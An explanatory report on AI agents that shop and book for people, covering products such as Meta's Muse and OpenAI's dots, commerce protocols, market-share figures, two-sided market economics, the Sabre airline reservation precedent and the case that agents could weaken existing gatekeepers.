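# How AI agents that buy and book for people could concentrate power over access to goods and services

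## What AI agents do between a person and a seller

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person. In shopping, this can mean finding a product, comparing offers, booking an appointment or paying. A chatbot answers questions but leaves the user to act. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) illustrates the difference with email: a chatbot helps with the wording, whereas an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to reply, and send the answer.

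In agentic commerce, an AI agent carries out part or all of a purchase. Agentic commerce became a mass-market product in the second half of 2026. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have released personal agents since the middle of the year. Expert users had already used agents to book restaurants and tennis courts, evaluate health insurance plans and register with new doctors. Some of what agents book is scarce, such as Saturday tables at a popular restaurant. If most people sent an agent to get one, the companies that run the agents could influence who eats there.

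The *provider* is the company that runs an agent and sets its rules, such as Meta or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The *seller* supplies the good, table, appointment or service, and need not be a business. A passport office, for example, is a seller in this sense. Many sellers already reach their customers through a *platform*, meaning an existing marketplace or booking site such as Amazon or Resy. A platform or provider becomes a *gatekeeper* once sellers have to go through it to reach a large group of customers. (In European Union law, "gatekeeper" is also a formal designation that the European Commission gives to certain large firms under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on them.) One company can have several of these roles. Google runs an agent and also owns Google Shopping, Flights and Hotels.

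Agents differ in how much of a purchase they handle. Some only recommend a short list of options, and the user goes to the shop to buy. Others choose one option, fill the basket and pay. Most agents that can pay ask for approval first, which blurs the distinction between the two kinds. But a user who approves the one option on the screen without looking at any others has, in effect, let the agent choose.

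Agents also differ in whom they belong to. According to LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, the academic paper *The Coasean Singularity?* compares an agent supplied by a shop or platform to a rented bowling shoe, which is easy to use but belongs to the bowling alley. A "bring-your-own" agent follows the consumer's preferences from shop to shop. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, two of the main agents on sale, don't fit neatly into either type. They go where the user sends them, but Meta and OpenAI own them and decide how they work.

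### A table for four on Saturday

By August 2026, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to the reservation services OpenTable, Resy and Yelp, and had begun offering bookings on every plan, including the free one. A user can ask ChatGPT for "a table for four on Saturday", for example. *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (Komando, 2026) describes how diners use the feature.

The request gives a day and a party size, but no hour, district, price or cuisine. Komando advises users to state where, when, how many people and what they care about. When they leave something out, the provider's design determines whether the agent asks a question or makes an assumption. If it makes an assumption, the user can detect it only from the results, for example by noticing that every restaurant offered is Italian and has a table at seven.

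Agents can increasingly fill the gaps from memory. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once, and can recall friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page for dots, likewise promises an agent that learns its user's preferences and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The provider decides what the agent stores and how much weight stored facts get against new instructions. Users have some control. Meta, for example, lets them tell Muse to forget specific things, and shows them a full audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. But an audit trail records actions, so a diner who reads that Muse searched for vegan restaurants within a mile may still have to guess which old conversation led Muse to choose that distance.

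Next the agent retrieves the options it will compare, called the *consideration set*. A restaurant outside this set cannot get the booking. For ChatGPT, the set depends on OpenAI's partners. OpenTable covers restaurants worldwide, Resy covers only the United States, and Yelp covers only restaurants in the United States and Canada that use its Guest Manager product. A restaurant that keeps its bookings in a paper diary appears in none of them. The user sees open times at the restaurants in the set, but no list of those left out.

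The sources behind an answer can be just as hard to see. In May 2026 France's competition authority asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini several hundred shopping questions. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, ChatGPT consulted the forum Reddit for 87.4 percent of the questions about finding something to buy, but cited it in 1 percent of its answers to them. The authority treats these tests as illustrative because they are not statistically significant.

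Komando's sample request ends by telling ChatGPT to book the best restaurant. To rank the candidates, the agent has to weigh price, distance, reviews and free times, along with anything else the provider has trained or instructed the model to favour. The user sees the ranking, perhaps with a few reasons, which may leave out commercial ones. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa whom LaMontagne interviewed, points out that without a disclosure rule an AI company can take advertising money and never tell consumers what drives a recommendation. *Steering* means moving a user's choice towards an option that benefits the provider or its partners more than the user. Providers publish some of their ranking rules. OpenAI states in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that since August it has given more prominence to plugins (add-ons that link ChatGPT to outside services) that people keep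 using after installation. This seems sensible, and it also helps services that already have loyal users.

After the diner picks a restaurant or leaves the choice to ChatGPT, the agent collects the party size, date, time and contact details, adds special requests such as a birthday, and books through a partner's system. The user may first see a request for permission to connect to OpenTable, Resy or Yelp, the three partners OpenAI chose.

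The next step is payment, which this example lacks. ChatGPT's restaurant bookings have no payment step, so it can't book prepaid tasting menus or ticketed dinners. For other purchases, Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that hides the user's real card number by generating a one-time number. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November, also keeps card details from the agent, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) commits the company to a security check on every purchase. Both providers currently have their agents ask before they spend, but they set that rule themselves and could relax it. The agent also asks for approval only after it has interpreted the user's request, guessed at their preferences and ruled out nearly every restaurant in town.

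Last, the result is stored in more than one place. The reservation platform now holds the diner's name, phone number and email address, and the diner has to go back to that platform to change or cancel the table because ChatGPT cannot. The provider can keep a record of what the user asked for and accepted, which is useful for the next request. Again, the provider largely decides how it may use that record. Meta, for instance, has said that it does not share people's Muse conversations with its advertising systems.

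### Website, telephone or protocol

An agent can reach a seller by operating the seller's website as a person would. Muse runs on a virtual computer in Meta's data centres with its own browser, in which it opens pages and fills out forms. ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks, can do the same on some sites that require a login. OpenAI's example is booking an appointment at a motor vehicle office. The user types in the password, which the model never receives. This method doesn't require the seller to agree to anything or build anything. But it is clumsy, because the agent must navigate pages designed for people, and sellers can try to block agents. WebMCP is an intermediate approach in which a website offers its functions directly to an agent in the browser.

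An agent can telephone a restaurant that keeps its bookings in a paper diary. Google demonstrated such calls in 2018 with Duplex, a system that rang a hair salon and a restaurant and spoke in a synthetic voice. The seller needs no software to take a call, but a member of staff has to answer it, which limits how many agents a small restaurant can deal with on a Friday afternoon.

The remaining route is a *commerce protocol*, a shared technical standard that agents use to read a seller's catalogue, order and pay. Providers would like most purchases to go this way eventually. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts in October that the company expects the market to move away from agents that navigate every site like a human (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

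The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) was one of the two leading commerce protocols in 2026. OpenAI developed it with Stripe and launched it in September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. Anyone may use and adapt the ACP specification under its open-source Apache 2.0 licence, but to sell through ChatGPT, a shop must still apply to a programme, submit its product catalogue and then set up dedicated connections for the agent to use.

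Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with a coalition that includes Shopify, Walmart, Visa and Stripe. Under UCP, a seller lists what its shop can do in a file at a standard address on its own website, where agents look for it. In April, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the Tech Council that steers the standard, so Google now shares control with several of its largest rivals. Stripe is involved in both UCP and ACP. The two protocols do not work with each other, so a seller that wants to support both has to build for each.

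Other standards handle narrower parts of the job. LaMontagne lists the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect an agent to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets one agent find another and hand it a task. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's consent in digitally signed statements, called mandates, that set out what an agent may do. Separate mandates cover the user's intent, the contents of the cart and the payment, and the user can revoke them.

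Adoption appears to have been slow so far. In May 2026 the firm Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites and found 26 that had implemented UCP, according to PPC Land. The count is seven months old, and a few very large shops could matter more than thousands of small ones, but 26 is a tiny number for a standard with such backers. ACP adoption is harder to count from outside because sellers apply to join instead of posting a public file. In ACP's best-known test, Walmart's checkout inside ChatGPT reportedly converted shoppers into buyers at about a third of the rate of links to Walmart's own site. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) recounts that OpenAI soon backed away from Instant Checkout and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products. In November OpenAI added a Business Hub where verified firms manage their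 ChatGPT profiles, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) presents as a shift from selling to discovery. Two days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, designed to let businesses accept payment through their existing systems.

Companies are still working on new standards. Meta is developing a Personal Agent Protocol with partners including Shopify and Walmart, so that a consumer's agent can deal directly with a business's agent instead of using its website. Li conceded that adoption would probably be uneven, because some businesses are wary of giving up their relationship with the customer. The French authority wants such standards to be developed openly, so that no dominant company gains excessive control over them.

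### The agents on sale and how much people use them

Muse is the most widely used agent of the new kind. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, free for most purposes, and people can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. A quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. The number of people who have set up an agent is a loose measure of use. *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published by The Information, cites internal figures from a few weeks after the launch, when a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it will have a financial interest in what the agent buys.

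OpenAI has a far larger audience but has opened its agent to only a small part of it. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Dots are available only to some business customers and to subscribers on the Pro plans, which start at $100 a month. When Dots launched on 29 September, Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not get them. ChatGPT Wallet was at first open only to American Pro subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said people should expect a mass-market product someday. Cheaper plans include some of the same abilities, such as restaurant bookings and, for Plus subscribers, the browser in ChatGPT Work. That browser has replaced an earlier product, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now lists as unavailable.

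Google's agent works through Gemini and Microsoft's through Copilot. Colville stresses that both draw on products their makers already own, 29 for Google and 18 for Microsoft. Mastercard has also brought its own payment system for agents to Microsoft's Copilot Checkout. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a digest of Casey Newton's reporting for the newsletter Platformer, describes Instinct, the outsider on the list, as a personal agent that people use by messaging it. The digest adds that Instinct had captivated Silicon Valley shortly before Muse and dots appeared.

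The traffic these agents send to websites has grown fast from a small base. Angelo (2026) reports in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise over 45 days after the release of Instinct and Muse. The security firm HUMAN found that agent requests to the sites it protects grew 2.6 times in October alone, and that Muse sent 59 percent of them. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, names Anthropic as the only company besides Meta and OpenAI with a meaningful presence in HUMAN's count, so Google's and Microsoft's agents barely appear in it. The count may understate their activity, since a booking that an agent makes through a protocol or on its provider's own pages may not look like a browser visit.

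Very little of this traffic ends in a purchase. In HUMAN's data, 85 percent of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9 percent reached a checkout, although checkout requests roughly doubled during the month. On Black Friday, more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, while agents placed about one order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). Muse placed 53 percent of those agent orders, according to figures from the fraud-prevention firm Forter reported in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

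One order in 6,150 is less than 0.02 percent, which by itself is too small a share to suggest much power over access. But a company can also influence what people buy without handling the payment. If a shopper asks ChatGPT for three good pairs of headphones and buys one of them on the manufacturer's site, no agent has placed an order, but the shopper chose from ChatGPT's list. This influence is weaker than it would be if the agent had paid, because a person who clicks through still sees the shop's prices and other headphones, and can change their mind. The count of retail orders also leaves out restaurant reservations and doctors' appointments, where no money may change hands at the time of booking and where scarcity matters most.

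### Four terms and five views

*Self-preferencing* means favouring one's own products over those of rivals that depend on the same channel. A supermarket does it when it puts its own cereal at eye level and other brands near the floor. An agent from Google would do it if it sent every traveller to Google Hotels, even when rooms cost less elsewhere.

*Multi-homing* is the use of several channels at once, so that no single one controls access to the customer. A rider who checks two taxi apps and takes the cheaper car is multi-homing, and so is a driver who works for both. The opposite is *lock-in*, in which a person stays with a provider because they would lose data, settings or convenience by leaving. Many people stay with a mediocre bank because switching would mean moving every standing order. Someone who switches agents might lose two years of stored information about their allergies, their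 shoe size and which of their friends don't get along.

*Non-price allocation* means deciding who gets something scarce by a rule other than who pays most. A bakery that sells its last loaf at the usual price to the next person in the queue allocates by order of arrival. Restaurants mostly do the same with Saturday tables, hospitals allocate partly by need, and some concerts hold a lottery for tickets. An agent that can check for a free table every few seconds has an advantage under only some of these rules.

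Predictions differ on who will gain power over access when agents buy and book for people. Some people, including Colville, expect a handful of agent providers to become the new gatekeepers, because users will increasingly see only what their agents retrieve. Others expect agents to weaken today's gatekeepers, since an agent can compare every shop with almost no effort from the consumer. More sceptical observers think sellers and existing platforms will keep their power, because they control the stock, restaurant tables and websites and can refuse to deal with agents. Where goods or bookings go to whoever asks first, the people with the fastest agents may gain the advantage, whichever company supplies those agents. The most serious prediction is that governments and companies able to cut off a person's access will use that power to coerce people.

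## The case that a few providers will become gatekeepers

Two writers at the Open Markets Institute, an American research group that campaigns against monopolies, make the strongest case that providers will control access to customers. One of them, George Colville, argues that the large AI companies want a single assistant to replace the dozens of apps and websites people now use to buy groceries, book holidays and deal with public services. If most people come to rely on such an assistant, a shop it leaves out loses them as customers. Colville expects this to give providers more power than Amazon, Google and Apple have today.

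Sally Hubbard's argument, summarised in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, starts from the legal meaning of the word "agent". An estate agent or a lawyer has a duty to serve the client, but the company that controls an AI agent may earn its money from somebody else. A traveller who asks such an agent for an airline ticket can't tell whether it found the best fare or a more expensive one that earns the provider a commission.

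Colville accepts that providers could use their position fairly, and that the danger is smaller where people can easily change agents. But the companies now launching agents already own many of the operating systems, browsers and messaging services through which people would find a rival. In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish the risk that the owner of an operating system shuts out competing agents from the risk that a powerful agent itself becomes a gatekeeper and steers demand. Either can happen without the other, and ChatGPT became the most used assistant although OpenAI owns no phone operating system.

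France's competition authority takes a similar but more cautious view. It opened an inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026, received about 40 contributions and published an opinion in July. In the opinion, the authority describes how the market is structured and which abuses that structure would allow. It does not accuse any company of breaking the law, and it considers it too early to predict how the market will develop.

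### What the 84 percent measures

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to a figure from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the market, Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

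These are shares of people, not of purchases. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) describes the measure as unique users across mobile app and web. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini at 662 million and Claude at 245 million. Dividing each number by its share gives about 2.4 billion each time. This suggests that Sensor Tower added up the users of every assistant, in which case someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. An 84 percent share is therefore compatible with many people using several assistants. The numbers are also rough, since Google's own count for Gemini in the same month was over 900 million.

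Most of these people have probably never had an agent buy anything. The Autorité de la concurrence's definition of "agent" includes assistants that only answer questions, so a student who asks Claude to explain an equation counts as much as a traveller who asks it to plan a holiday. In July, the Autorité found no service in France that could complete a purchase by itself.

Other measures give a different top three or a different leader. ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90 percent of time spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Meta's Muse led in orders placed on Black Friday, with 53 percent. Meta is not among the three companies behind the 84 percent, and Muse did not exist when Sensor Tower did its count. So the 84 percent is weak evidence about which companies will control shopping, but better evidence that there will be few of them, since a handful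 of companies lead on every measure so far.

The ranking of those few providers can still change quickly. ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in a year, partly because many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War. The French authority concluded that no company was yet strong enough to lock up the market in agentic commerce.

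### Why it is easier to enter than to grow

A start-up can launch an agent without training a model. It can rent one from a cloud company (Amazon's Bedrock service offers more than 100, and Google's Model Garden more than 200) or run one that its developer has published for others to use. Large companies do this too, such as Amazon, whose shopping assistant relies partly on Anthropic's models. The Autorité de la concurrence therefore finds that entering the market is easier than training a model, although a start-up that rents depends on a supplier that may also be its competitor.

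Getting large is much harder, mainly because a new agent has to find users. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, and Microsoft can put Copilot inside Word and Excel. Meta can offer its assistant in WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. (In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp.) More users also generate more data about which answers people accept. That data helps the provider improve the agent, which attracts more users.

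Colville tries to measure this advantage by counting each company's products, and finds 29 for Google and 18 for Microsoft. Google's include Android, Chrome, Gmail, Maps and Google Pay, and Microsoft's include Windows, Edge, Outlook, Teams and LinkedIn. Colville also classifies each product by whether it steers people towards the company's own services, and whether it shares data or connects with the assistant in ways closed to others. The totals are a weak measure, because Google Slides counts for as much as Android. Following one task through the list is more useful. Someone who wants dinner on Saturday might ask Gemini on an Android phone, which could check Google Calendar for a free evening, find a restaurant on Google Maps and put the confirmation in Gmail. A rival would need permission or a technical connection at each step.

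Cost is another obstacle, because an agent works through a task in many stages and each one uses computing power. The French authority cites a study by the consultancy EY, which put the cost of one chatbot answer at 4 cents in 2023 and that of a complex task organised by an agent at an average of $1.20 in 2026. At that rate, giving a million people one free task a day would cost about $440 million a year. Meta can pay for that out of its advertising income, whereas most start-ups would have to charge users from the beginning.

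However, OpenAI and Anthropic both grew large without owning a phone operating system or an office suite. OpenAI did so by being first, and Anthropic largely by reaching businesses through other companies' products. Being built into a widely used product can also bring disappointing results. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in 2024, but the French press has reported that OpenAI considers the results poor because Apple gave ChatGPT too little exposure.

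Agents also lack direct network effects, the strongest protection social networks have against competitors. A person joins WhatsApp because their friends are on it, but gains nothing directly when a friend starts using ChatGPT. The Autorité de la concurrence sees this as a possible advantage for newcomers. But it does find indirect network effects, since an agent with many users attracts more app developers and advertisers, which can make it more useful or cheaper to run. Such effects helped Google's search engine stay dominant for two decades, so the lack of direct effects is only mildly reassuring.

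### How competing providers can each have a monopoly

Even three or four strong competitors might not be enough to protect sellers. *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006), by the economist Mark Armstrong, explains why. The paper is about businesses that connect two groups, such as newspapers, which connect readers with advertisers. One case it analyses is the *competitive bottleneck*, in which people on one side use a single platform while those on the other side join several.

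Suppose that every diner in a city uses exactly one agent, and that half use ChatGPT and half use Gemini. A restaurant that wants to reach ChatGPT's users has to go through OpenAI. Better terms from Google wouldn't help it reach them, because Google can only bring it Gemini's users. Each company therefore has a monopoly over access to its own users, however hard the two compete to win them.

How much a provider can charge for that access depends on how much the seller would lose without it. Suppose a seller earns $20 on each sale, before any commission, and makes 20 sales through one agent. If it would lose all 20 by refusing to deal with the agent, it is better off paying any commission below $20 a sale.

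Now suppose that half of the buyers would come to the seller directly if the agent stopped listing it. If the seller refuses the agent's terms, it makes 10 sales and earns $200. If it accepts and pays $10 a sale, it keeps $10 on each of 20 sales, which is also $200, so it will pay at most $10. In general, the highest commission a seller will accept equals what it earns on a sale multiplied by the share of the agent's buyers it would lose by refusing. If it would lose only one buyer in ten, the limit falls to $2.

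This calculation does not include the number of providers. A third or a tenth agent changes the limit only if it gives the same buyers another way to reach the seller, so much depends on multi-homing, meaning buyers' use of more than one agent. A diner who checks both ChatGPT and Gemini can still find a restaurant that has left one of them, so the restaurant risks losing much less business by leaving.

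The share of buyers a business loses when an agent leaves it out also depends on what they asked for. Someone who asks for a restaurant by name will probably notice that it's missing and call it, but someone who tells an agent to "buy a phone charger" will get another brand and may never know. So being left out should hurt makers of interchangeable goods more than businesses with a loyal following.

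The bottleneck is also weaker when a seller has more customers than it can serve. The example assumes that the seller can't replace a lost sale. But a restaurant that turns people away every Saturday can refuse an agent, lose 20 bookings and fill the tables from its waiting list. It would pay almost nothing for Saturday bookings, though it might pay for help on a quiet Tuesday. A provider can therefore charge the most to sellers with tables or stock to spare. Its power over who gets a scarce table must come from something else, such as how fast its agent can book.

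Armstrong's model also predicts that providers, competing for users, will spend much of what they take from sellers on low prices or a free service. Muse fits this pattern, since it is free for most purposes and Meta plans to charge businesses. A provider could charge sellers heavily without making enormous profits, and its users might be happy. The cost falls on sellers, some of whom will stop selling through agents, and on any customers they pass it on to. If a shop raises all its prices to cover agents' commissions, people who don't use an agent pay too.

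A high commission on a few sales irritates sellers, but a provider has power over access in the larger sense only if sellers can't survive without its channel. Sellers can still survive without agents, which send less than 5 percent of the traffic that French shopping sites receive. *AI agents*, an English-language press release from the Autorité de la concurrence, says this share could grow to between 20 and 25 percent by 2030. The forecast is less solid than it looks, because the authority did not model it but took it from estimates by some of the companies that answered its consultation. The current share may also be far below 5 percent for many shops. Huang puts the share of visits from AI assistants above 1.5 percent for Walmart and Target, two large American retailers that have connected their shops to assistants, and lower for Amazon, which limits their access.

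Even with 25 percent of visits, agents would trail today's two largest channels. In the first half of 2024, about 48 percent of visits to French shopping sites came directly and about 39 percent came from unpaid search results. The authority points out that search engines and price comparison sites did not cut shops off from their customers completely. That weakens the more dramatic predictions, but many shops already treat Google as a gatekeeper, and few could do without a quarter of their visitors. If four agents split that quarter, each provider would have less power to ruin a shop than a single provider controlling all of it, even if each could charge the same commission per sale.

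### What providers charge for now and what critics expect

*Commissions* have begun on a small scale. OpenAI charged merchants a fee on purchases made through Instant Checkout, which it has since dropped, and Meta has not yet introduced its planned fee on Muse sales. Colville predicts that an agent with gatekeeper power could charge excessive commissions, but no agent provider has yet had that power. The closest evidence comes from older intermediaries such as Uber. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, cites University of Oxford research on 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25 percent to 29 percent after it introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, and on some trips it exceeded half. Uber disputes the figures. If they are right, they show how a company that sees both what the customer pays and what the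 supplier receives can widen the gap between them.

*Paid placement* exists next to AI answers but has not been shown to exist inside them. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and the number it displayed grew more than sevenfold between March and May. It first asked for $60 per thousand views, a high price that had dropped to $25 by April. The drop suggests that advertisers still have alternatives, though prices in a trial may not mean much. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, gave up its advertising tests for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic has said it will keep Claude free of advertising.

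OpenAI says that one system displays the advertisements and another writes the answers, so that payment cannot change a recommendation. The Autorité de la concurrence did not establish that a similar separation exists for commercial partnerships. It also describes a format, still being tested, in which a user who clicks on an advertisement starts a conversation with the advertiser. A user could easily mistake this for more advice from the agent. Colville predicts that agents will favour partners and advertisers in the answer itself, and that sellers will have to pay to be considered at all.

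Places in an agent's answer are valuable because there are so few. A search engine usually shows ten links on its first page, and a shop's own search shows at least ten products. According to the authority, an agent typically shows a few options, at least three, and the provider sets the number in the agent's instructions. A user can ask for more but has to think to ask. A kettle ranked fourth, which would appear on a search engine's first page, may therefore be missing from an agent's answer.

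*Exclusive terms* are mostly a prediction. A provider might require a seller to offer its lowest price only through the provider's agent, or refuse to list services that compete with its own. The authority raises the second possibility for the apps that companies build inside agents. The practice seen so far is selective access. ChatGPT works with three reservation services, for example, but they remain free to deal with other agents. One respondent to the French inquiry warned that small businesses could become invisible because they can't afford to negotiate special deals with model developers. But access can also get easier for them. Shopify, which runs online shops for businesses, opens its eligible merchants' catalogues to ChatGPT without the merchants having to do anything.

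AI providers are already getting customer data that used to go to sellers. A shoe shop can normally see which pairs a visitor looked at before buying one. If the visitor compares shoes inside ChatGPT and then follows a link, the shop sees only the last step, while OpenAI can see what the person wanted and what they turned down. Retailers told the Autorité de la concurrence that losing this data makes it harder to improve their recommendations and stock. A provider could also use the data to compete with sellers, as the European Commission accused Amazon of doing in 2020. In 2022 Amazon promised to stop using independent sellers' private data in its own retail business. OpenAI and Anthropic don't run shops, so they have less reason to compete with sellers this way, but they could sell insights or advertising based on what they learn.

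Of the ways a gatekeeper could use its power, *personal pricing*, in which each customer pays a price based on what the seller knows about them, has the least evidence from agents. Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative looked for price differences on the grocery delivery service Instacart by having 437 volunteers shop for identical items, and published the results in December 2025. Manchon reports that a dozen eggs from one shop in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said it had set the prices at random without using personal data, and it ended the tests within two weeks of the report. The episode shows that a platform can charge people different prices for the same eggs without their noticing, but not that anyone used personal data to do so, and no AI agent was involved.

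Hubbard worries that an agent that has read a person's emails and handled their purchases could know better than any seller how much that person is willing to pay. If the provider shared that knowledge with sellers, or took a percentage of each sale, it would gain when the user paid more. Providers already have this knowledge, at least about heavy users, but there is no evidence yet that any provider has used it this way.

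### How airlines ranked flights on travel agents' screens

Airline reservation systems are the closest precedent for most of these levers, because they too stood between customers and competing sellers. In 1976 American Airlines and United Airlines began installing terminals for their systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. Most passengers then bought tickets from a travel agent, who typed in a route and a date and read out flights from the screen. Other airlines paid to have their flights in the systems. Most agencies used only one system, so an airline had to be in every system to reach every agency. Armstrong's 2006 paper uses these systems as an example of a competitive bottleneck.

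The order of flights on the screen strongly affected which ones travel agents booked. A 1982 study by American found that agents chose a flight from the first screen 92 percent of the time, and the flight on the first line more than half the time. American and other airlines that owned booking systems adjusted the ranking to put their own flights first. They could do this without showing anything obviously false, for example by changing how much weight the system gave to a connection or to the gap between the requested and actual departure times. New York Air, a low-cost competitor, eventually abandoned its route from New York to Detroit after those flights dropped to the bottom of Sabre's list. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that favouring the airline's own flights was "the competitive raison d'être" for building Sabre.

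The owners also charged some airlines much higher booking fees than others, and often gave close competitors the worst terms. They could see rivals' bookings in detail, so they could tell where a competitor was gaining passengers.

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then regulated airlines, issued rules against these practices. A system owned by an airline could no longer use an airline's identity to rank flights in its main display. It had to charge every airline the same fees and offer any booking data it sold to all airlines on the same terms. The rules also limited contracts with travel agencies to five years.

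The rules removed the crudest bias, but airlines still had to be in every system, and the fees could be high even if they were equal. A 1988 study by the Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, found that fees were well above the systems' costs. Agencies that used an airline's system also continued to book that airline unusually often, even with a neutral display. This suggests that a rule about ranking does much less to limit the price of access than to reduce bias in the ranking itself.

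The department let the rules lapse in 2004, with the ban on biased displays ending in July. By then American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling many tickets on their own websites, so the department expected competition to make the rules unnecessary. Airlines gained more freedom to bargain over fees. But in January 2011 Sabre, which American had created, moved American's flights lower in its search results during a dispute over the airline's plan to reach travel agents directly. US Airways sued Sabre in the same year over contract terms that kept it from offering cheaper fares elsewhere. In 2022 a jury found that Sabre had unlawfully monopolised the market and awarded US Airways one dollar in damages.

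The comparison with AI agents is strongest on attention and money. Busy travel agents chose the first flight listed, and a busy person may accept an AI agent's first suggestion. The reservation systems collected fees from airlines and passed part of the money to travel agencies to keep them loyal, much as a provider might use sellers' commissions to fund an agent that is free to users. The 2011 dispute shows that an intermediary can have a reason to demote an airline without owning a competing one. This matters for OpenAI, which owns no restaurants or hotels but negotiates with companies that book them.

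The comparison with airline reservation systems is weaker on how firmly customers are tied to one system. Travel agencies had leased terminals, trained staff and contracts lasting years, whereas a person with a phone can open a second agent in seconds. French shops also now receive almost half of their visits through websites, and airlines in 1984 had no similar channel. Because of both differences, a seller that refused a provider's terms would lose a smaller share of buyers, which limits the commission the provider could charge.

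Bias was easier to detect in Sabre, however. Two travel agents who entered the same route and date could expect the same list, and a regulator could check whether the ranking used the airline's name. An AI agent's list can change with the wording of the request and with everything the provider has stored about the user. If two people get different hotels, the reason may be a commission or something one of them mentioned in the past, such as having a dog.

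## The case that agents will weaken gatekeepers

The first line of Sabre's screen was valuable because travel agents were in a hurry. Today's gatekeepers also profit from people's lack of time. A shopper who looks only at the first few products on Amazon never sees what the other sellers offer, so sellers pay to appear near the top. An AI agent can keep reading past those first results. If it can also search everywhere, understand the small print and change shops with almost no effort, sellers have less reason to pay for a customer's attention, and the companies that sell that attention lose power.

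Economists call the time and effort of looking for a better offer *search costs*. The optimistic case is mostly about what happens when these costs fall close to zero.

### Two shops or fifty

Suppose fifty shops sell the same headphones at prices that range evenly from $80 to $120, and a buyer can't tell which shops are cheap without looking. Checking a shop takes effort that the buyer values at $5. One shop charges $100 on average. The lower of two prices averages $93.33, so the second check saves $6.67 and is worth making. A third would save only another $3.33, which is less than the effort it takes, so the buyer stops at two. (In general, the lowest of *n* prices averages 80 + 40/(*n* + 1) dollars.)

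When checking a shop costs an agent one cent, it is worth checking fifty shops, because even the fiftieth check saves about 1.6 cents on average. The lowest of fifty prices averages $80.78. Including the cost of searching, a buyer pays an average of $103.33 for the headphones when searching by hand and $81.28 when using the agent, about $22 less.

The shops also have to lower their prices. Suppose each pair costs a shop $70. When buyers check two shops, a shop charging $95 beats the other one 62.5 percent of the time, and that price earns it the most per visit. When agents check all fifty, a shop charging $95 almost never makes a sale, because it sells only if the other 49 all charge more. Its most profitable price is now $80, the lowest in the market. Its competitors have the same incentive to cut prices, so they undercut one another and the price moves towards $70.

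A top ranking loses its value for the same reason. Suppose a marketplace lists the fifty shops and a thousand buyers check only the first two lines. A shop charging $95 on one of those lines can expect to sell 625 pairs at a profit of $25 each, or $15,625. It would pay the marketplace almost that much for the position, since it would sell nothing on the third line. If a thousand agents read all fifty lines instead, the shop sells as many pairs from the last line as from the first, so it has no reason to pay for a higher position.

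### From reading the small print to bypassing the platform

Law professors Gal and Elkin-Koren made this case in *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), years before language models could shop. They expected software to compare much more than prices, including contract terms and offers in languages the buyer can't read. Shops have little reason to offer fair terms if nobody reads them. Once software reads them, shops have to compete on contract terms, and people who shop for themselves may get better contracts too.

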